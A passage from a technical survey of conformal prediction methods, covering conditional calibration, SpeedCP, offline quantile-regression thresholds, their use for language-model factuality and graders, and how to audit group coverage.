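where the sum includes the new point. The fit treats all the points alike, so each term has the same expected value, and that value must be zero. The new point's term is the coverage error for w.

Some scores lie exactly on the fitted threshold. They count as fully covered, although minimizing the loss requires only part of that coverage, so they can only raise coverage when w is non-negative. With continuous scores, there are at most d such points, which gives the factor d/(n + 1).

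With 20 groups and P(G) = 0.1, the excess coverage is at most 20/(2,001 × 0.1), or about 0.10, for 2,000 calibration points, and about 0.013 for 15,000. At a 90 per cent target, the first figure puts the upper bound at about 100 per cent, so it adds no useful limit. The upper bound is conservative because it allows for all 20 points on the threshold falling in the same group. The lower bound holds for any sample size and does not require a smooth score distribution, so it also applies to discrete answers.

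The guarantee averages over calibration sets, so it is not directly comparable with the high-probability bounds for BatchGCP. Like BatchGCP, conditional calibration does not guarantee the target coverage where groups overlap unless the user lists the overlap as a group. In the earlier example with groups A and B and no intercept, the new point has almost no influence on the fit once the sample is large, so coverage in the unlisted overlap would be close to 73.6 per cent with either method.

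### Exact coverage through randomisation

Users who want coverage of exactly 1 − α can add a random step. It uses the dual of the quantile regression, an equivalent problem with one variable ηᵢ per data point. This variable is −α if the point's score is below the fitted threshold, 1 − α if it is above, and between these two values if it is exactly on the threshold. At the solution, Σ w(Xᵢ)ηᵢ = 0 for every weighted sum w of the features.

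The ordinary version accepts a guess if the new point's η is below 1 − α. The randomised version draws a number U uniformly between −α and 1 − α and accepts the guess if η < U. For a given η, this happens with probability 1 − α − η. The expected coverage error for w is therefore −E[w(X)η], which is zero because the terms w(Xᵢ)ηᵢ sum to zero and all have the same expected value.

In the example with scores 1, 2, 4 and 7, the new point's η is −0.3 for guesses below 4, 0.2 between 4 and 7, and 0.7 above 7. The ordinary cut-off is 7, which gives 80 per cent coverage when the target is 70. In the randomised version, the cut-off is 7 when U exceeds 0.2, which happens half of the time, and 4 otherwise. These cut-offs cover 80 and 60 per cent of new cases respectively, so the average coverage is exactly 70 per cent.

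But the same input can now get a different set each time the user runs the method. In *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) identify two main drawbacks of their earlier method: the random step can change the threshold substantially, and every new input requires extra computation.

### What kernel classes promise instead

A list of features protects only the weightings the user thought of. To protect the neighbourhood of every possible input, the class would need a weighting centred on each one, which would make it infinite-dimensional. A threshold function from such a class can fit every score exactly, including the guessed one, so the method would accept every guess. Gibbs and colleagues therefore let the threshold be the sum of a flexible kernel part, f_K, and an ordinary weighted sum of features. They penalise only the kernel part, by λ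 times its squared norm.

The penalty costs some accuracy in coverage. For a non-negative weighting w with kernel part w_K, coverage in the reweighted population is

1 − α − 2λE⟨f_K, w_K⟩/E[w(X)],

apart from a small term for points on the threshold. The inner product ⟨f_K, w_K⟩ measures how much of the fitted threshold points in the direction of w. If w uses only the unpenalised features, w_K is zero and coverage is on target. For other weightings it can be too high or too low, but the user can estimate the error by putting the threshold function fitted to the calibration data into the formula. The error of this estimate shrinks roughly like √(d log n/n). So the user gets an estimate of local coverage where no method could guarantee the target.

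The same approach works for all weightings with bounded slope. Coverage differs from the target by at most λL/E[w(X)] plus the term for points on the threshold, where L is the steepest slope of w. The proven bound on the threshold term is much weaker here, and the prediction sets can be very conservative with more than a few input variables. For both reasons, Gibbs and colleagues prefer kernels in their experiments.

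### How a few fits replace infinitely many

Trying every value of t would take infinitely many regressions. Gibbs and colleagues avoid this by proving that the new point's η never falls as t rises. The accepted guesses therefore form a single range with upper limit t*, and the prediction set contains every y with s(x, y) ≤ t*. When the score is the absolute error, this set is always an interval around the prediction, while the full conformal set isn't always an interval.

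Binary search can find t* to within a thousandth of the initial range with ten regressions.

Without a penalty, the regression is a linear program (a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints), which allows a faster method. The user fits the n calibration points once. Adding a new point whose score lies exactly on this fitted threshold keeps the fit optimal, and the new point's η can be taken as zero. From there, the algorithm moves t up or down and solves a small system of linear equations to update the solution at each value of t where the solution changes. It stops when η reaches the cut-off. All new inputs share the initial fit, and each needs only its own updates. On a 2020 laptop, the time per input depended much more on the number of features than on the number of calibration points, and updating was far faster than running one regression per input.

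A third option needs one regression per input and no search. If the score cannot exceed some known value M, the user can insert t = M and keep every y with s(x, y) ≤ f_M(x). The resulting set contains the exact set, so its coverage is still at least 1 − α, but it may be larger than necessary.

Full conformal prediction took 200,000 fits of the predictor for the 1,000 new inputs. For the same inputs, conditional calibration needs one fit of the predictor, one quantile regression and 1,000 series of updates. If it uses binary search, it needs about 10,000 small regressions instead of the updates.

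### The Communities and Crime experiment

Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on the Communities and Crime dataset, where the task is to predict a community's rate of violent crime from its population size, unemployment, income, racial make-up and age structure. They assumed the user mainly cared about unequal coverage between communities of different racial make-up, so the unpenalised features were an intercept and the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents. They also applied a Gaussian kernel to all the variables together. The scores were the absolute errors of a linear regression, and the target coverage was 90 per cent. Each of 200 random splits had 650 training points, 650 calibration points and 694 test points.

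Conditional calibration reached the target coverage in the whole population and under all four racial weightings, while split conformal prediction reached it only in the whole population. Gibbs and colleagues also looked at communities where one racial group's share was above the 50th, 70th or 90th percentile. None of these subgroups was on the list, so the theorem did not apply to them, but coverage was still better than with the split method.

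The kernel part gave a map of estimated local coverage, which was too low for older communities and too high for communities with high median incomes. At two locations that Gibbs and colleagues checked in detail, the estimates closely matched the coverage measured on test data. The neighbourhoods around these locations were fairly wide, each with an effective sample size of about 275 of the 694 test points. The user could respond by adding age to the unpenalised features, although the guarantee does not strictly apply to a class chosen in this way.

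A further comparison on the same data used conformalized quantile regression, which estimates quantiles of the answer during training and then shifts them by a constant to get marginal coverage. Its coverage matched the target on average but deviated from it when the test cases were weighted by individual features. Conditional calibration with all the variables as features removed these deviations and produced sets of similar length. The two methods can be combined, as they were here, by using the score from conformalized quantile regression with the threshold from conditional calibration.

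Another test covers the case where the user cannot observe the relevant groups. The RxRx1 dataset contains microscope images of cells, and the task is to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells received. Image quality varies between laboratory experiments, but new images are not labelled by experiment. Gibbs and colleagues used data that they had not used for calibration to train a classifier to predict the experiment from the image, and took its predicted probabilities as features. Coverage was close to 90 per cent for all the experiments and cell types, whereas it varied widely with the split method.

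In a simulation where no feature had any relation to the answer, adding features to the class produced longer intervals and larger coverage errors for the weighting with the worst coverage.

### SpeedCP: following the solution instead of searching

The fast updates for linear programs do not work for kernel classes, because the penalty makes the problem quadratic. The original method therefore uses binary search and fits a new kernel regression on n + 1 points at every step. *SpeedCP* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) replaces this search with a solution path, which describes exactly how the fitted threshold changes as t rises.

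The algorithm divides the points into those below the fitted threshold, those above it and those exactly on it, which are called the elbow. As long as no point changes category, only the coefficients of the elbow points vary, and they vary linearly with t. The algorithm can calculate the next value of t at which a point enters or leaves the elbow, jump to it and update the solution. It starts where the new point enters the elbow and stops where that point leaves, which gives the limit t*. Each step inverts a matrix whose size is the number of elbow points plus the number of unpenalised features. In the worst case that is as large as the whole dataset, but in the experiments the elbow was much smaller.

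SpeedCP applies the same idea to the penalty λ. It follows the solution through all values of λ instead of trying a grid, and chooses the best value by cross-validation, together with the kernel width. For inputs with very many variables, it first compresses each input to a few numbers. Coverage is then local only to the extent that those numbers distinguish between inputs, and the sets may be wider if the numbers describe the input badly.

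Liu and colleagues summarise their method as 40 times as fast as that of Gibbs and colleagues, with intervals 30 per cent shorter. The table shows their results for three collections of molecules. A neural network predicted one property of each molecule, and the calibration used three numbers taken from the network's last layer. The target coverage was 90 per cent, and the figures are averages over 50 random subsamples of 2,000 molecules.

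| Data | Set size: SpeedCP | Set size: Gibbs and colleagues | Set size: split | Time: SpeedCP | Time: Gibbs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 1.14 | 1.92 | 1.12 | 31 s | 1,531 s |
| QM7b | 0.90 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 33 s | 1,890 s |
| ESOL | 1.79 | 2.68 | 1.80 | 15 s | 625 s |

SpeedCP was 40 to 57 times faster, and its sets were 33 to 41 per cent smaller. They were about the same size as those from split conformal prediction, which took less than a hundredth of a second. SpeedCP took longer than the split method, but its coverage stayed near 90 per cent in every region of the compressed space, while the split method's coverage fell short in some regions.

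SpeedCP's algorithm explains why it is faster, but not why its sets are shorter. Both methods solve the same kind of regression, so with the same kernel and penalty they should return the same sets. Part of the difference must come from tuning, since the original method fixes the width of the kernel and tries only a grid of penalties. Liu and colleagues also attribute the difference to the original method's numerical solver, which they say returns conservative approximations. That cannot fully explain it, because in a synthetic test with a linear predictor, the original method's sets were about a third larger than SpeedCP's yet missed more of the answers (12.3 per cent compared with 10.5). The 30 per cent gain is therefore best read as an improvement over one implementation.

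The guarantee requires the kernel width and penalty to be fixed independently of the calibration data. Liu and colleagues usually tuned both on the calibration set to save data and found little effect on coverage, but they recommend tuning on separate data when enough is available.

### Fitting the threshold once

Duchi argues that the offline method, which fits the threshold function once without the new input, is already as accurate as possible in one important sense. His high-probability bound on the coverage error, described earlier, scales as √(dα(1 − α)/n), apart from a logarithmic factor and the size of the group. His work with Areces, Cheng and Kuditipudi shows that, for any class of weightings with values of 1 and −1 and complexity d, some distribution of the data produces an error of at least a constant times this square root, with a probability that does not shrink as n grows.

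This lower bound holds for every method that computes a threshold for each input from the calibration sample, so it also applies to conditional calibration without randomisation. Including the new input in the fit removes the bias in average coverage, but it cannot remove the variation between calibration sets.

Duchi compared the offline and per-input methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. He used 10,000 calibration points and ten random combinations of image features, then measured coverage among the test images in the top and bottom fifth of each combination. Both methods had close to 90 per cent coverage in these groups, whereas coverage with a constant threshold varied more. Over all test images, the offline method covered slightly too few cases and the per-input method slightly too many. The offline method was roughly 8,000 times as fast.

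In a smaller synthetic test with one input variable divided into five bins, the per-input method took about ten times as long as the offline method when Duchi included the time for the offline fit, and 2,000 to 4,000 times as long when he excluded it. With 800 calibration points, the two methods had similar coverage in each bin. With far fewer, the offline method's coverage fell slightly short within the bins, even though he had adjusted its level to compensate for the small sample.

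The CIFAR-100 test was an easy case for the offline method because it had 1,000 calibration points per feature. The method does worse when d is not small compared with n.

### How far the offline fit falls short

Gibbs and colleagues simulated a linear model with one yes-or-no feature per input variable. Plain quantile regression covered noticeably too few cases at d/n = 0.05 and d/n = 0.1, while conditional calibration stayed close to the target for each calibration set, although no theorem guarantees this. In their later paper, with 300 data points and a 90 per cent target, the same undercoverage was visible with 15 and 30 features, and with 90 features the miscoverage was more than twice the intended 10 per cent.

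A formula by Bai, Mei and colleagues, which Duchi uses, predicts the size of the bias. For normally distributed features and α below one half, coverage is approximately

1 − α − (d/n)(½ − α).

Duchi tried two corrections that fit at a stricter level. One inverts this formula and fits at miscoverage level (α − d/2n)/(1 − d/n). The other copies the "+ 1" of the split method and multiplies the target coverage by 1 + d/n. The table shows both corrections for a 90 per cent target.

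| d/n | Predicted coverage without correction | Level from the inverted formula | Level from the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 89.96% | 90.04% | 90.09% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 94.4% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 100% | Impossible |
| 0.3 | 78% | Impossible | Impossible |

The prediction of 78 per cent at d/n = 0.3 agrees with the simulation with 90 features and 300 points. In Duchi's own simulation, the inverted formula worked better than the simple rule, which was somewhat too cautious. He has no proof that either restores exact coverage. Both also stop working at moderate d/n, because a quantile regression's target level cannot exceed 100 per cent.

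Gibbs and Candès (2025), in *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions*, explain why including the new point helps here. They study penalised linear regression in the limit where the number of features is a fixed fraction of the number of data points. In this limit, the fitted coefficients do not converge, however large the sample. Full conformal prediction still reaches its target coverage for the dataset at hand, but a method that compares new residuals with training residuals falls short by an amount that does not shrink as the sample grows. The proof assumes a linear model and absolute residuals. In their simulations, full conformal quantile regression, the type of fit that conditional calibration uses, showed the same pattern. They also prove that, in their setting, the penalty can be chosen without the new point, which gives some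 support to tuning λ by cross-validation.

### Correcting the offline fit

Duchi called for a way to estimate the bias from the data. The 2025 paper by Gibbs and colleagues provides one based on leave-one-out coverage, which is the share of calibration points that are each covered by a threshold function fitted to all the other points. This measure avoids overfitting, but computing it directly takes n regressions.

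The dual variables from a single regression on all the data show which points the leave-one-out fits would cover. As explained above, a point whose score lies exactly on the threshold fitted without it can have η = 0, and η never falls as the score rises. The score of point i is therefore at or below the threshold fitted to the others if ηᵢ is negative, and at or above it if ηᵢ is positive.

The paper uses this shortcut to tune two corrections. The first adjusts the level of the quantile regression until leave-one-out coverage matches the target. In simulations this worked up to d/n = 0.1, but beyond that even the highest level covered too few cases, which is consistent with the table above. Adding a ridge penalty fixed this. Several combinations of level and penalty can then give the right coverage, so the method uses the one whose misses are least correlated with the features. The second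 correction fixes the intercept at a constant, fits the other coefficients around it and chooses the constant in the same way. It also needs a penalty when d/n is large.

Once tuned, both corrections take no more time per new input than ordinary quantile regression, and neither has a random step. The paper's third method is a version of conditional calibration without the random step, but it still needs extra computation for each input. The proofs show that coverage converges to the target as d and n grow in proportion, but they do not give the finite-sample guarantee for each group that conditional calibration has. The corrections are designed mainly for marginal coverage, and the three methods differed considerably in how well they covered particular parts of the population.

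Users who need a finite-sample marginal guarantee from a single fit can divide the held-out data instead. *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (2025) uses one part to estimate how the score's quantile depends on the input, adjusts the scores accordingly, and runs split conformal prediction on the rest. The usual marginal guarantee holds, but coverage at individual inputs approaches the target only in large samples and under smoothness conditions.

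| Method | Work for each new input | Coverage in listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Offline fit | One weighted sum | Approximate, with high probability for the set at hand; too low when d/n is large |
| Offline fit with leave-one-out correction | One weighted sum | No finite-sample guarantee; overall coverage correct in the limit |
| Conditional calibration | A series of updates | At least 1 − α on average over calibration sets |
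| Conditional calibration, randomised | A series of updates | Exactly 1 − α on average over calibration sets |
| Conditional calibration with a kernel, by SpeedCP | A solution path | On target for unpenalised groups; estimated error elsewhere |

The ratio d/n is a reasonable first guide to whether to recompute the threshold for every input. With 20 groups and 15,000 calibration points, the formula predicts a bias of about 0.05 percentage points, far less than the chance variation between calibration sets, so recomputing would gain almost nothing. With only 200 calibration points, the predicted bias is 4 percentage points. Small groups need a separate check, because a group with only a few calibration points can be badly under-covered even when d/n is tiny for the whole sample.

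## Applying these methods to language-model answers

Nobody can test every possible text, so conformal methods for language models either delete claims from one answer or choose among several sampled answers. The context is the prompt, sometimes together with features of the answer, such as its length. A group is a set of prompts, such as all questions on one topic or all requests for biographies of little-known people.

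Full conformal prediction is infeasible for language-model answers because every candidate text would need its own training run, or at least its own run of the network with in-context learning. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. The methods below therefore leave the model unchanged and calibrate only a threshold.

### Deleting claims until the rest is safe

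*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, which shortens an answer until the remaining text is free of false claims with probability at least 1 − α.

1. Collect n calibration prompts and let the model answer each one.
2. Split every answer into short claims that can be checked separately.
3. Give each claim a confidence. One measure asks the model for five more answers to the same prompt and counts how many of them contain the claim.
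4. Label each claim true or false. The score Sᵢ of answer i is the highest confidence of any false claim in it, or −∞ if it has none.
5. Take as threshold q the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.
6. For a new prompt, generate, split and rate the answer in the same way. Delete every claim with confidence at or below q, and let a model join the rest into prose.

The remaining claims are all true exactly when the new answer's score is at most q, so the rank argument for split conformal prediction applies. Each answer contributes one score, however many claims it contains.

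Suppose that two of nine calibration answers have no false claims, and that the other seven have scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. With an 80 per cent target, k = 8 and q = 0.7. A new answer whose claims have confidences 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 keeps the first two. With a 90 per cent target, q rises to 0.9 and only the first remains.

The shortened text also represents a prediction set, which contains every statement that implies it. The set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes every statement that names a particular town or farm in Kentucky as his birthplace. Deleting details makes the set larger. The set for an empty answer contains every statement, so an empty answer always counts as correct.

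Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three collections and labelled the claims by hand. For biographies, deleting about half the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25 to 80 per cent. For questions typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised it by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth raised it by a similar amount.

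The standard deviation of coverage across random splits was about 9 percentage points, roughly what chance alone would produce with 25 prompts to set the threshold and another 25 to test it.

In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i and got one of them wrong. The method deleted that step and left a correct but unfinished solution. But it evaluates each claim separately, so it can also delete a step that later steps depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the approach to chains of reasoning.

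### Calibrated confidence in single claims

A claim's confidence is calibrated if claims with a confidence of 80 per cent are true 80 per cent of the time. Coverage concerns the whole text that remains after deletion, so calibrated confidences do not guarantee it. If an answer has 25 claims, each with a calibrated confidence of 98 per cent, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 25 are true is only 60 per cent. Conformal factuality reaches its target even with uncalibrated confidences, but it deletes more true claims when the confidences are poor.

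In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) studied both guarantees on the same data. They had Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct write biographies of 8,541 people. They divided the people into 77 overlapping groups, using five attributes singly and in pairs. The attributes included sex, nationality and the number of facts about the person in the public database Wikidata.

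For Llama 2 with confidences based on repeated answers, a logistic regression without group information reduced the typical calibration error to about 1.5 percentage points overall. The error was still about 24 points in the worst group, people from Europe or the Middle East with few Wikidata facts. Adding group indicators to the regression reduced the worst group's error to about 8 points. A multicalibration method that corrects one cell at a time, as BatchMVP does for thresholds, had a worst-group error of 12 points, compared with 28 for the same kind of correction without groups.

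Most of the computing went into producing the data. For each model, Liu and Wu used about 310 hours on one A100 graphics processor, including 75 hours to check claims against Wikipedia. New prompts don't require that check, but computing this confidence measure still involves generating four extra answers per prompt and splitting them all into claims. Generating and splitting these answers took about 16 times as long as writing the original ones.

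### Coverage by group

Liu and Wu call their group version of conformal factuality "multivalid", but it is designed only to give the right coverage within each group, not at each threshold. Across the two models and three confidence measures, the ordinary methods had almost no coverage error overall but an average error of up to 10 points across groups. Using group information reduced this average error and hardly changed the number of claims kept.

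The gains were smaller than for calibrated confidences. With Llama 2 and a 90 per cent target, adding group indicators to a quantile regression reduced the average error from 5.8 to 1.9 points in the five groups that improved most, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.7 points in the five that worsened most. These groups are extremes, so they exaggerate the typical change. The smallest groups also had only about 85 test biographies each, so chance alone produces an average error of about 2.6 points in a single split.

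On a smaller dataset of 683 people, using group information did not improve coverage. Liu and Wu suspect there was too little data, which is plausible because the smallest groups had about seven test biographies.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied conditional calibration to the same kind of task. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 8,516 biographies and used a cubic polynomial to vary the threshold with the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The method allowed up to three false claims per biography, so an answer's score was the fourth-highest confidence among its false claims.

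They measured coverage in five groups, from people with fewer than 100 page views in a month to those with over a million. Coverage varied with popularity under a single threshold but was accurate in all five groups under conditional calibration. Conditional calibration kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. The guarantee covers only weightings that are cubic polynomials in the number of views, so the accuracy within these groups is an empirical result.

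*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) includes simpler alternatives in its comparison, which uses 300 texts on each of eight topics from three open models. The paper's own method doesn't require the topic as an input. It uses a numerical summary of the prompt to rescale the scores before split conformal prediction, much like the method in *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage*. The table gives coverage for Gemma 3 12B with an 80 per cent target, averaged over 100 random splits.

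| Topic | One threshold | Rescaled scores | Separate thresholds | Conditional calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 86.1% | 80.1% | 79.3% | 82.2% |
| Biographies | 75.4% | 79.8% | 79.7% | 82.5% |
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Books | 86.1% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Cities | 86.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
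| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Average share of claims kept | 17% | 18% | 18% | 11% |

The Mondrian method, which calibrates each topic separately, would work best here for a user who knows the topic of each prompt. Rescaling performed almost as well without topic labels, but it guarantees only marginal coverage, and its results varied more between splits.

Rubashevskii and colleagues attribute the excess coverage of conditional calibration to its demand for coverage in every group. This can't be the whole explanation. Because the topics don't overlap, conditional calibration would give essentially the same thresholds as separate calibration if both used the same scores and data. The difference probably comes from the confidence scores, which the conditional version tunes, or from how it divides the data.

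All four methods deleted most of the text. Only about 14 per cent of Gemma's claims were false, judging by the baseline for a random ranking, yet even the methods that kept the most text deleted about 82 per cent of all claims. They must therefore have deleted about four fifths of the true ones. Better thresholds can't fix this, because the confidence scores separate true and false claims poorly. These models are small, so the figures are weak evidence about how much text the methods would delete from a leading model's answers.

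### Lowering the promise to keep more text

Cherian and colleagues offer two ways to keep more text, one of which is to improve the confidence measure. They combined four measures and chose the weights that kept the most claims after conditional calibration. On medical questions with a 90 per cent target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24 to 39 per cent.

An exact version of this tuning would recompute the threshold for every held-out answer at each of 1,000 steps. Instead, one quantile regression was fitted at each step and used for all the held-out answers. The final calibration still included each new prompt, so the shortcut did not affect the guarantee.

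The other way is to let the target vary with the prompt. The user sets a minimum share of claims to keep, such as 70 per cent, and uses separate data to learn which target 1 − α(x) would keep at least that share. The threshold regression then uses the pinball loss for α(x) at each point. In one example about the shingles vaccine, a 90 per cent target deleted nearly the whole answer, while a 63 per cent target kept almost all of it.

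A varying target is useful only if it is honest. Cherian and colleagues guarantee that, for every listed group G and every listed range I of targets,

P(no false claim | X ∈ G, 1 − α(X) ∈ I) = E[1 − α(X) | X ∈ G, 1 − α(X) ∈ I].

Among similar prompts with stated probabilities between 70 and 80 per cent, the shortened answers are correct between 70 and 80 per cent of the time. This property resembles multicalibration but holds on average over calibration sets. It requires the regression to include an indicator for each combination of group and probability range. In a simulation with only a constant feature, the stated probability was unrelated to the true one.

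On the medical questions, the method kept at least 70 per cent of the claims in most answers, with stated probabilities between 50 and 85 per cent. Biographies were harder, and the stated probability of no false claims would rarely have exceeded 50 per cent, so Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims.

### Choosing among several sampled answers

Deleting claims makes little sense when a question has a short answer. The alternative is to sample several answers and return a set meant to include at least one that is correct. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) does this with conditional calibration. A second model, the verifier, rates each sampled answer, with lower ratings for better answers. A prompt's score is the lowest rating among its correct answers, and the threshold depends on how difficult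 the prompt looks. If none of the sampled answers is correct, the returned set cannot contain a correct answer, whatever the threshold.

The tests used Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 95 per cent target, and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with a 70 per cent target. "Worst group" is the lowest coverage among five difficulty levels for GSM8K and two groups for TriviaQA.

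| Method | GSM8K: coverage | Worst group | Answers returned | TriviaQA: coverage | Worst group | Answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 | 73.4% | 55.9% | 1.00 |
| One threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 | 69.5% | 49.3% | 0.90 |
| Threshold function fitted once | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.01 | 69.5% | 68.7% | 0.97 |
| Conditional calibration, shortened set | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 | 68.4% | 62.8% | 0.88 |
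| Conditional calibration, stricter level | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 | 70.0% | 69.2% | 0.99 |

The stricter version is designed to meet the target for the specific calibration set used. The shortened version drops all answers sampled after the best-rated one. This can remove the only correct answer, so the coverage theorem does not apply to the shortened version.

Adapting the threshold raised coverage in the worst group, but fitting the threshold function once did almost as well as recomputing it for every prompt. On GSM8K, returning only the best-rated answer gave worst-group coverage within about 2 points of the conditional methods, and a user would probably prefer one answer to more than four.

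The choice of features mattered more on TriviaQA. When the threshold depended only on how much the sampled answers disagreed, the shortened version's worst-group coverage was 45.1 per cent, lower than with a single threshold.

### Model-based graders

Many developers use one language model to grade another's answers. These grades are numbers, so ordinary conformal intervals apply. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses split conformal prediction to put intervals with a marginal coverage guarantee around a grader's ratings, without retraining the grader.

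These intervals can be too wide to be useful. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) compared eight conformal methods on LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model that grades answers about images. The best had 90.0 per cent coverage with an average width of 3.05, which would be about three quarters of the range on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the others had coverage far above the target, but their intervals were too wide to be informative. The three graders in the study gave exactly the right rating only 32 to 34 per cent of the time, so narrow intervals were hardly possible.

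Multicalibration addresses a different problem, the systematic biases of graders. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) studies graders that compare two answers and output a probability that people would prefer the first. For each known bias, it defines groups of answer pairs, such as those in which the first answer is longer, and multicalibrates the probabilities on these groups. On five benchmarks, the correction reduced these biases and made the graders more accurate. The method produces calibrated probabilities but not prediction sets, so a user who needs coverage still has to add a conformal step.

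### When the guarantee fails

All the coverage guarantees above require the new prompts and answers to be exchangeable with the calibration data. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), which studies models that look up documents before they answer, lists several ordinary changes that can break this assumption. Users may phrase their questions differently, or the developer may replace the model that writes the answers or the one that splits them into claims. Misleading material in the documents can also break it.

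Group-conditional guarantees still hold if only the proportions of the listed groups change. They do not extend to new topics or to harder questions on existing topics.

Recalibrating after a model update is especially laborious because the existing labels are for the old model's claims. The biographies in Liu and Wu's data contained 24 to 35 claims on average, so recalibrating on 1,000 prompts would require labelling roughly 24,000 to 35,000 new claims. Keeping the old threshold is risky even if the new model is more accurate overall, because its remaining errors may have higher confidence scores.

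Labelling is expensive, so developers may be tempted to have a model do it, but the guarantee then applies to the model's labels, which may be wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo check its own medical claims against reference answers, and Liu and Wu relied largely on Llama 2 for checking, including for biographies it had written. If 90 per cent of shortened answers pass such a check but 5 per cent of those contain an error it missed, true coverage is at most 85.5 per cent. A checker can also wrongly reject true claims that the reference does not mention, which makes the method delete them. If the checker is less reliable for obscure subjects, measured coverage can be equal across groups even when true coverage differs.

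Even with perfect labels and exchangeable prompts, a method can reach its coverage target by returning almost nothing. Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as correct, so a method may achieve high coverage in a difficult group only by deleting nearly every claim. With sets of sampled answers, an empty set counts as a miss, but a method with a 70 per cent target can still return nothing for many of the hardest prompts. Developers comparing groups therefore need each group's coverage, share of claims kept and share of empty answers.

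## Testing whether the promised coverage holds

A coverage guarantee can fail because the data violate its assumptions, the user misapplies the method, or the software contains an error. An audit looks for such failures by comparing prediction sets with known answers. It has five steps.

1. Fix the target, the groups, the ranges of thresholds and the smallest shortfall that would matter, before looking at any results.
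2. Hold out fresh labelled cases that played no part in training, tuning or calibration, ideally from the place and period in which the system will run. Keep all the records of one person together.
3. Run the finished system on these cases exactly as its users will.
4. For each group and range of thresholds, record the number of cases, the coverage and the size of the sets. Count empty sets and sets that contain every possible answer separately.
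5. Attach an uncertainty to each coverage figure, and allow for the number of figures.

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited forecasts for patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease. They named the highest-risk group for eight attributes, such as age, diagnosis and genetic risk, before looking at coverage. Sex had no obvious high-risk group, so they chose men by convention.

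### How many test cases a group needs

If a group has m independent test cases and true coverage c, its measured coverage has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/m). When true coverage is 90 per cent, the standard error is 3 percentage points for 100 cases and 1 point for 900. Measured coverage of 87 per cent is therefore unremarkable in a group of 100 but strong evidence of a shortfall in a group of 900.

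Checking coverage at each threshold takes far more data. Suppose an audit has 15,000 test cases, 20 groups and 100 threshold values, and each case belongs to 10 groups. The 2,000 group-threshold cells then hold 75 cases each on average, as in the earlier BatchMVP example, so the standard error is about 3.5 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take 180,000 test cases. Merging the thresholds into ten ranges gives 750 cases per cell and a standard error of 1.1 points, but coverage that is too high at some thresholds can then offset coverage that is too low at others in the same range.

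These standard errors apply to one calibrated system. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) distinguishes sampling error in the test set from error in the calibrated threshold. Suppose a group's threshold comes from 99 calibration points, and an auditor measures 87 per cent coverage on 900 test cases. The system in use almost certainly falls short of 90 per cent coverage. But the choice of calibration points alone makes coverage vary with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the result is not evidence that the method is faulty. To test the method, the auditor has to repeat the calibration on many random splits.

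*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports measured coverage of 94.2, 89.7 and 79.7 per cent for targets of 95, 90 and 80. The paper sensibly notes that such small shortfalls do not prove the method invalid, but that the evaluation cannot be said to have met its targets.

### False alarms when there are many groups

Even if true coverage were exactly 90 per cent in all 2,000 cells, some would show much lower coverage by chance. A cell with 75 cases has a 0.7 per cent chance of showing coverage of 80 per cent or less, so about 14 cells would do so. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would flag about 69 cells, and the lowest coverage observed in any cell would typically be about 76 per cent.

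Even when only a few groups are tested, a small one can appear under-covered by chance. Zhong and colleagues counted a group as under-covered if its coverage fell more than 1 percentage point below the target. One of their groups had 45 test visits. If visits were independent and true coverage was 90 per cent, a group of that size would be counted as under-covered 47 per cent of the time. Their averages across groups are stronger evidence. With a single threshold for all patients, coverage fell short by an average of 6.1 points (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 8.9) in groups with high clinical or genetic risk, and by 0.0 points in demographic groups.

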